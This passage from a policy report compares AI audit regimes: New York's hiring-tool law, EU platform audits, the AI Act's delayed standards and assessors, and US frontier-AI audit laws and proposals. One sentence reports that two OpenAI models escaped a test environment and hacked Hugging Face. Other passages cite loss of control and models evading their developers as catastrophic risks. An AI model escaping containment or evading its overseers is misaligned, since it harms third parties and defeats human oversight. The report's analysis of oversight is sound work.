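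| Independence | No financial stake in the employer or result; employer chooses and pays | No related services for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result, ten years at most; platform chooses and pays |
| Penalties | $500–1,500 per violation per day | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

New York's most serious failure is that nobody knows which audits are missing, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The city made this worse by waiting for complaints from people who couldn't know either. Stricter rules on auditors' independence would hardly help, because an employer can avoid the auditor altogether. However, the city's calculation is easy to repeat, so state auditors could check the 32 companies the city had reviewed and show that it had missed things.

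In the EU, it is clear which platforms must be audited, but the auditors' conclusions are hard to interpret. Auditors have a strong right of access to evidence but often lack an external standard to judge it by, so more access alone would not make two platforms' results comparable. The Commission could help by publishing minimum benchmarks for the duties that are easiest to measure, such as response times.

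A New York employer with a bad audit result can publish it, which might help someone win a lawsuit against the employer, or withhold it and risk a small fine that it will probably never pay. An EU platform can't avoid publication so easily, and the possible fine is large enough to worry any company. But the Commission can impose that fine only after establishing for itself that the platform broke the Digital Services Act, so a negative audit opinion alone is not enough for a fine.

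### Is it too early to judge?

Defenders of the EU's audits point out that they are the first of their kind. Platforms used to report on themselves, and Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics often questioned whether their data were complete and wanted them verified. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* described the first reports as the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. A Commission official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. He also saw a "loose" industry standard emerging.

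The official was defending his own institution's scheme, but the argument about records is a good one. Since the second round of audits, readers have been able to take a fault that an auditor reported in 2024, see what the platform promised to do about it, and check whether the 2025 auditor found it again. That doesn't necessarily make the emerging standard a good one, since audit firms and platforms are largely writing it between them.

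The same defence is weaker for New York's law. Wright and colleagues credit the law with making some employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them, and it has given auditors paying customers with whom to develop their methods. But after three years there is still no usable record, because employers post their reports on their own websites and can take them down. Wright and colleagues propose requiring employers to file reports in one format in a single public archive, and extending the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

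## The EU AI Act and its missing standards and assessment bodies

The EU's AI Act treats the retailer's hiring tool as high-risk but, unlike New York's law, does not require an outsider to examine it. The tool's developer, which the Act calls the provider, checks its own work. The Act requires outside checks for a smaller group of systems, which depend on technical standards and assessment bodies that were mostly not ready when the rules were due to apply.

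### Who needs an outside assessor?

The Act treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first kind is used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The second kind is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if the relevant law requires a third-party check.

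Before selling either kind, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* sets out the routes. Some involve an outside assessor, a notified body designated by a member state:

| System | Route | If harmonised standards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider assesses itself | Same route |
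| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider assesses itself or uses a notified body | The provider must use a notified body |
| AI in regulated products | The procedure in the product's own law | The manufacturer loses any option to assess itself that depends on standards |

The rule for biometric systems, summarised in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, also applies when a provider has followed the standards only in part. Common specifications, which the Commission can write, can replace standards in all these cases. Without either, more companies need a notified body, so delays to the standards worsen the shortage of notified bodies.

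A provider can normally choose any notified body, which it then pays. PIP had the same arrangement with TÜV Rheinland. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act's reliance on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, makes an exception for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. If one of them needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the notified body and can dismiss it immediately for inadequate work. The provider still pays the body directly but cannot choose a lenient one. This is an improvement, though it will probably affect few systems, mainly biometric ones.

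### The hiring tool assesses itself

If the vendor launches a new hiring tool in early 2028, the high-risk duties will apply. The vendor first needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incidents, and staff accountable for them. It must then identify the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep automatic logs, and test accuracy, robustness and security. It also has to give the retailer instructions and make sure a recruiter can overrule the score. It records all of this in the technical documentation.

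In the Annex VI self-assessment, the vendor checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows the tool meets them too, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

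For a facial recognition system, a notified body would examine the same kinds of material. It could also see the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If everything else was not enough, it could ask for access to the model's parameters. The hiring vendor does not have to show any of this to an outsider unless an authority asks for it. The vendor's assessment also does not cover the cut-off score, which the retailer chooses after buying the tool.

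Testing for ethnic bias requires sensitive personal data. The Digital Omnibus extended an existing permission to use such data for bias testing, so that it now covers the retailer as well as the vendor. One condition is that no other party may access the data. Read literally, this condition could stop an outside auditor from recalculating the impact ratios for ethnic groups. The auditor could still compare men with women, because sex is not in this category of data.

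### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a maximum error rate. A harmonised standard could specify which cases to test, which error rates to calculate and how to report them for different groups. The vendor and an inspector could then run the same test, though the standard might still let the vendor decide what error rate is acceptable.

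Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, as the European Commission explained in its request for the standards. The presumption takes effect when the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

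In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The first request came more than a year before the Act's final text was published, so work began while legislators could still change the requirements. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also blames limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered.

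In October 2025 the standards bodies introduced an emergency procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the vote, and the comments are held for the next edition. This saves time, but a standard could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. According to a European Ombudsman inquiry, a complainant had also asked the Commission about the transparency of the committee writing the standards and the range of experts on it.

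The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 gained legal effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development a week later. The vendor can use EN 18286 to show that it has organised its work properly, but still has no harmonised test for its tool's accuracy or bias.

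### Few authorities, and fewer assessors

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both, 12 had made partial progress, and six had named neither, according to a tally by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The medical device sector shows how this delays assessment. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. In 2026 Team-NB said that almost two years had passed largely unused and that designation might not begin until early 2027, which suggests that none of its members had yet been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB has an interest in the matter because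 its members want an easier designation process, but the count of authorities supports its complaint.

A notified body may assess only the types of system for which it has been designated. The Digital Omnibus lists codes for 11 kinds of product and three kinds of biometric system, plus eight for technologies such as image processing, generative AI and agents. This restriction should keep unqualified assessors out, but a country could have several notified bodies and still have none that could assess, say, a medical device based on generative AI.

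The Omnibus offers two shortcuts. Bodies that work under product laws can often make a single application covering both those laws and the AI Act. If authorities have already checked an existing body's independence and competence, it may also assess AI in products before it is designated under the Act, but it must apply for designation within 18 months, by late January 2028. One of the law's recitals describes the temporary power itself as lasting 18 months. If courts read it that way, the power will lapse about six months before the duties for products begin. Manufacturers could still have their products assessed before it lapses, if the existing bodies have time.

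### Was the delay justified?

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In its proposal, the European Commission cited delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. The final law also cites the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance", and states that keeping the original date would have unjustifiably raised companies' costs.

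This argument is strongest for biometric systems. Without standards, their providers would have needed a notified body, and if none existed, they could not legally have launched a new product, however safe it was. Even for the hiring tool, starting on time would have meant guessing what "appropriate" accuracy means, then perhaps repeating the work when the standard came out. Authorities in different countries might also have guessed differently.

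But the hiring vendor never needed a notified body, and nothing in the Act made its duties conditional on standards. It could have written its documentation, kept logs and registered its tool in August 2026. Legislators could have started these duties on time and postponed only those that relied on missing tests or assessors. The Commission was also partly responsible for the gaps, because it could have written common specifications after the standards bodies missed their deadline, and it was itself supposed to write the guidance.

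The postponement also exempts more systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. Under the Digital Omnibus, selling a single unit before the duties begin exempts later units of the same design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Vendors now have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including some that might make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

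Discrimination and data protection laws still give applicants some protection in the meantime. But applicants lose the evidence that the Act would have made vendors produce, which could have helped them use those laws. The delay was therefore reasonable for systems that needed an outside assessor, but it should not have covered the others.

It is too early to say whether the postponement rewarded lateness. Companies gained time because standards bodies, governments and the Commission were late, and none of them was penalised. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators agree to another postponement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement.

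### Is self-assessment an audit at all?

A critic could object that the hiring vendor assesses its own tool. The vendor chooses the test data, decides which results are acceptable and signs the declaration. No independent party has to agree before the tool goes on sale.

This is still a first-party audit in the broad sense, because the vendor examines its tool against stated criteria. But most of those criteria are too vague to ensure that two examiners would reach the same verdict, and the retailer learns only that the vendor approves of its own product. The exercise is closer to preparing a company's accounts, which is useful and necessary for an audit but is not itself an audit.

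The declaration has some value because a false one can lead to a fine and inspectors can check the documentation, but many countries were slow to appoint inspectors. An authority could recheck a random sample of self-assessments each year, as the colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Vendors would then have a reason to be honest even if the authority never checked most of them.

Providers can also decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, for example. New York has a similar problem because employers there decide whether the law covers them. But an EU provider must document its reasons and register the exempted system, so authorities can at least find it. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

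### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with extra duties for the most capable ones. No harmonised standards exist for these models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. European Parliament Research notes that following the Code does not give companies the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

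The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

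The second exception closely follows the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati had proposed a few months earlier. They argued that outside assessment should be the default because testers of general-purpose models have so much freedom over methods that a company could bias its own results. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers.

The Code adopts that default, but the company still selects the evaluator and is the first to judge whether an exception applies. The exception for similarly safe models is the more worrying of the two, because a company might wrongly conclude that its new model is no more dangerous than the last. An outside test could reveal the mistake, but the exception removes the requirement for one. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning if it has the staff to examine it.

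### Thirty-six people in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and evaluate them itself. It can also appoint independent experts to do this work. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

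In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

As a rough estimate, if half of the unit's 36 people carried out evaluations in three teams of six, and each evaluation took three months, the unit could complete 12 a year. If five developers each released four important models a year, the unit could not examine eight of the 20. Three months is a modest allowance, since METR took 11 weeks to study a single question at Anthropic. The other 18 people would have to handle correspondence, legal cases and incidents.

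The Digital Omnibus extends the AI Office's supervision beyond models to many AI systems. It says the office should have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. When it supervises AI systems, the office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which would help pay for successful cases but not for checks that find nothing wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

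Unlike private firms, public evaluators can demand access by law and publish bad news without losing a client, and their findings can lead to fines. A much larger AI Office could probably take over most of the outside evaluation for the handful of companies that train the most capable models. But it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else, and the outside experts it appoints might also work for the developers.

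Public evaluators are much less likely to replace private assessors for the many high-risk systems. Examining every hiring tool, exam-marking program and medical device would take far more staff than the authorities have. Soder and Oueslati wanted the EU to strengthen both public and private evaluation, with grants for private evaluators, accreditation by the AI Office and more government testing capacity. The TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for independent checks of frontier AI. The association represents testing companies that could sell such checks, but these companies also have laboratories and experience inspecting dangerous products. If private firms did the routine assessments, the AI Office could spend more time on serious incidents and on repeating a sample of the firms' work.

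## US laws on audits of frontier AI developers

The EU required conformity assessments before the standards and assessors existed, and then had to postpone them. US legislators have been debating the same problem in advance. Illinois requires audits of the largest AI developers from 2028 but doesn't specify what standards the auditors should use. California has begun to decide who may call themselves a qualified auditor, but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A draft bill in Congress would both require audits and set qualifications for auditors.

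### Auditors first or mandates first?

An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the state's attorney general would have received the results. The final law requires developers to publish their protocols but does not require them to hire an auditor. Legislators also removed audit requirements from a bill on companion chatbots and another on bias in health-care AI.

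The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked back at these bills in July 2026. It quoted the trade associations that had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and concluded that the obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard.

The letter is weak evidence for that, because the associations wrote it to oppose AB 1405, a bill to create a state enrolment scheme for AI auditors. One of them, TechNet, then opposed SB 813, which at that stage would have supplied the missing standards. TechNet did have a reason, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes and companies might face conflicting rules. Another signatory, the California Chamber of Commerce, preferred established standards bodies, whose committees work for many years. But a company that dislikes audits can say that the standards aren't ready and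 then object to each attempt to write them.

The associations were still right that an auditor needs something to audit against. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It argues that the blueprint's duties are a sequence with "unstated prerequisites" rather than a list, and that third-party audits depend on those prerequisites.

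Supporters of a mandate reply that few people will train for a job that hardly exists. A writer in Fortune (2026) argued that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification a distinct field and attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. Most of the experts now work at the companies that build the models, and on this view there is no shortage of technical talent. Waiting could also limit enforcement. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that without outside verification California might be able to enforce SB 53 only against fairly egregious violations.

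A mandate limited to frontier developers would not create a large profession by itself. If it applied to eight companies and each paid $2 million a year for its audit, the $16 million in fees would support 64 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads. That is fewer than the few hundred people who already assess frontier AI full time. Speakers at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* said that independent assessors already exist but that the field is "dramatically under-resourced". Fathom promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813, but this estimate suggests that its speakers were right to be concerned about funding as well as rules.

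Earlier mandates give each side some support. New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act brought auditors paying clients. But auditors of platforms under the EU law had to write many of their own criteria, and job applicants can learn very little from the audits published in New York. A mandate can probably create a supply of auditors, but it is less effective at establishing audit standards.

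### What Illinois ordered

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315; Illinois General Assembly) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

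The duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The vendor of the retailer's hiring tool would almost certainly not qualify.

The Act is about catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

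- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that harmed many children one at a time would not meet this definition.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In the framework, the company explains how it decides that a model may be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also hire an auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The first auditors may therefore have only a short record of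 compliance to examine, although California already requires the companies to publish similar frameworks.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and public reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Read literally, this scope excludes the next section, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The auditor can examine incidents only indirectly, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to them.

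An Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a framework promises to hold back any model that correctly answers 80 per cent or more of a set of questions about biological weapons, and the company's new model answers 79 per cent. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and followed its rule. Even if the limit should have been 60 per cent, the Act contains no other figure for the auditor to apply.

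An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in outside experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors, expressly ban auditors from selling them advice, or impose a waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it.

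The Illinois law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the materials on its premises. "Materials" is narrower than the Digital Services Act's "data and premises", and the Illinois law doesn't mention staff interviews or tests on the models. An auditor could argue that assessing a company's controls requires talking to the people who operate them, but a reluctant company could respond that the law only grants access to materials.

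The requirements for the audit report are better. The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain each material deviation, and assess the controls in detail. The auditor must also describe the methods used and the information reviewed, list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and make recommendations if the audit found deviations. The lead auditor must sign the report.

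Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The Act exempts any unredacted copy held by officials from public records requests, but it doesn't give them a clear right to demand one, so possibly nobody outside the developer and the audit firm will read the whole report.

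The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, and breaking the company's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save money. If it skipped every audit for five years and a court counted each missing audit as one violation, it would owe up to $13 million, compared with $5 million or more for hiring auditors. A company with billions in revenue can afford either, and will probably care more about what an auditor might find.

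### What are "generally accepted auditing standards" for AI?

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not define the phrase or direct any agency to do so. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" as a technical term for their rules on auditing financial statements, which do not cover testing a model for dangerous abilities.

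The phrase makes more sense if it includes the profession's standards for other kinds of assurance, such as ISAE 3000. These standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion. That may be enough for much of the Illinois audit, because the Act and the company's framework supply the criteria. An auditor can compare the tests the company promised with the records of the tests it ran, or trace a release decision to the person who approved it. But a promise of something like "appropriate" safeguards is too vague to meet ISAE 3000's requirement for suitable criteria.

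The Act also doesn't say whether the auditor must give limited or reasonable assurance. One auditor might interview a few managers and find nothing wrong, while another spends months testing records, and both could report that the company had substantially complied.

"Best practices" are even less settled. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of their organisation, but the standard does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his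 sister, sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and gets a job offer from the sister's company while he is assessing it.

This example is a caricature, but it is a useful test of the Illinois Act. The founder no longer owns shares, and a job offer isn't obviously a "financial interest", so he might be eligible under the Act too. He would have to disclose his conflicts in the report, which would help readers unless the developer redacted them. Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. The Illinois Act reduces that pressure slightly, because the developer has to give an auditor access every year, though not necessarily the same one.

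For now, the first few auditors will probably define the phrase through their work in 2028, much as the big accounting firms' readings of the Digital Services Act became the working standard for platforms. The attorney general could dispute an auditor's reading in court, but only after a bad audit became known.

### California vets the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The scheme takes effect on 1 January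 2027.

The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an IVO. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance over false statements in an audit report or cybersecurity lapses.

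The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transport and every other sector. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. It requires the agency to look at existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. California will therefore vet the auditors but largely leave them to propose their own tests.

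California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the governor's office. A 2025 version would have let auditors enroll with the state and let the public report misconduct. The state Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), recorded an official estimate that this would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The registry is for auditors of all kinds of AI, and the cost would be large if it served only frontier audits.

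Early versions of SB 813 offered audited developers protection from lawsuits. The enacted law treats an audit only as relevant evidence in court, so developers have less reason to volunteer for one.

The Illinois and California laws could complement each other. An Illinois developer could hire a firm that California had designated, and an auditor could cite California's criteria as evidence of best practice. But Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due. If the agency uses all its time, developers that hire an auditor early in 2028 will have to choose without them. IVOs first report to the legislature at least a year after their designation, so there may be little evidence of how well the scheme works until 2029.

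### Regulatory markets and their critics

The idea behind IVOs comes from a 2019 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve it. Every drone company has to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government supervises the regulators instead of the companies. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, published by Fathom, describes Hadfield as a key architect of this approach and says she gave the opening address at Fathom's February 2026 workshop on IVOs.

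One attraction of private regulators is that they can change their tests within a month. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, feared that technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they took effect. Competition among private regulators should also reward those that find a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

The usual objection is that drone companies would shop for a lenient regulator, as auditees can shop for a lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. That could work for drone accidents, because there would be enough of them to count, but it works badly for catastrophes. If a strict regulator's clients caused one every 1,000 years on average, and a lax regulator's clients one every 100 years, the chance of a clean record after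 ten years would be 99 per cent for the strict regulator and about 90 per cent for the lax one. The government would most likely see two clean records and have no grounds for withdrawing either licence. It would have to inspect the regulators' work directly, or count near misses, which developers may prefer not to report.

Fathom's version also drops the requirement that companies buy a regulator's services. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, AI companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Hadfield and Clark's market would require a company to choose a regulator even if it found them all too strict. Under Fathom's voluntary system, the company could forgo verification, so a strict IVO would have to compete with that option as well as with lax IVOs.

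The other main worry is capture by developers. A handful of frontier developers would make up most of an IVO's possible clients, and a government short of experts would need the developers' help to decide what a good assessment looks like. California's working groups are a mild example. Engineers from competing companies know the technology and may disagree, but they share an interest in criteria that their employers already meet.

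Fathom answers that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate bodies. This separation is a safeguard, but California's enacted law only partly achieves it, because independent verification organizations (IVOs) propose their own testing methods and the agency only has to approve them.

### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would combine a mandate like Illinois's with official vetting like California's. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue, suspend and revoke IVOs' licences, set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and review their findings. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO every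 six months.

The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. It could therefore question the 80 per cent limit in the biological weapons example, whereas an Illinois auditor could only check compliance with it. The IVO would have access to staff as well as unredacted documents.

The draft would also pre-empt state law. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply by following a federal law with equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incident reports, but the state decides which federal rules count as equivalent. Pre-emption could take that decision away from Illinois, and how much of the state's audit requirement would survive depends on the final wording.

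Even with IVOs, the federal government would still have to pay to build its own expertise. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the Center's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. The think tank wants mandatory vetting before release, by either the Center or IVOs, but says both options need a properly funded Center. An agency that can't examine a model would struggle to tell whether an IVO had examined it well.

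Trahan's office later published the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July. Its definition of a critical safety incident is close to Illinois's. Congress has passed neither proposal. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addresses the dispute over whether evaluations or standards should come first by starting both at once. Developers would have to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, while the government developed standards, provided funding and explored licensing. In 2024, the company thought it would take years of trial to work out the right standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research,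 and wants unsafe models blocked from release.

The Anthropic proposal improves on Illinois's approach in an important way by having the evaluator publish the review. She could say whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether she disagreed with its risk estimate, but would still have to keep some technical and security details confidential.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's proposal |
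|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every six months | Yes, regularly |
| Who decides which assessors qualify | The developer, within broad conditions | A state agency | A federal agency | Not settled; a licensing system is one option |
| Subject | Compliance and internal controls | Risks of an AI system | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | The developer's risk report, models and safeguards |
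| Who publishes findings | The developer, with redactions | Nobody has to | The federal agency, in aggregate | The evaluator |

The proposals differ most over what happens after a bad result. Of the three that Fathom compares, the Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that an outside assessor found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom prefers a mechanism that can stop a dangerous release. Testing models before release seems to have little point if a failed test can't delay the release.

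The White House obtained a looser commitment in an accord released on 29 September 2026, which calls on AI companies to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, and much of it also applies to Illinois.

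State legislators are also still working on audit laws. Virginia has had a bill, HB 797, and California's ASSURE Act followed in December 2026, three months after Governor Newsom signed the voluntary scheme.

### What would make the audits work?

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports the aim of outside assessment but doubts that a legal mandate alone can achieve it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential AI risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law whose scope is too narrow to change much. The Illinois Act has a gap in addressing the harms that affect people most, because it covers only catastrophes, while most people are more likely to encounter AI when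 they apply for a job or a loan.

The organisation's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), describes problems that no legislature can solve alone. Evaluations that measure what the assessor intends are notoriously difficult to design. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

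These problems affect some American schemes more than others. An Illinois auditor can do much of her work now, because checking whether a company kept its promises doesn't require a settled science of AI risk. The IVOs in the federal draft would do more useful work, but they would rely far more on their own opinion to judge whether safeguards are adequate. This is a reason to start with compliance audits and add the harder judgments as methods improve, provided that nobody presents the early audits as proof of safety.

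*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify their claims. The report finds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem for this to work. It also recommends that the government receive enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

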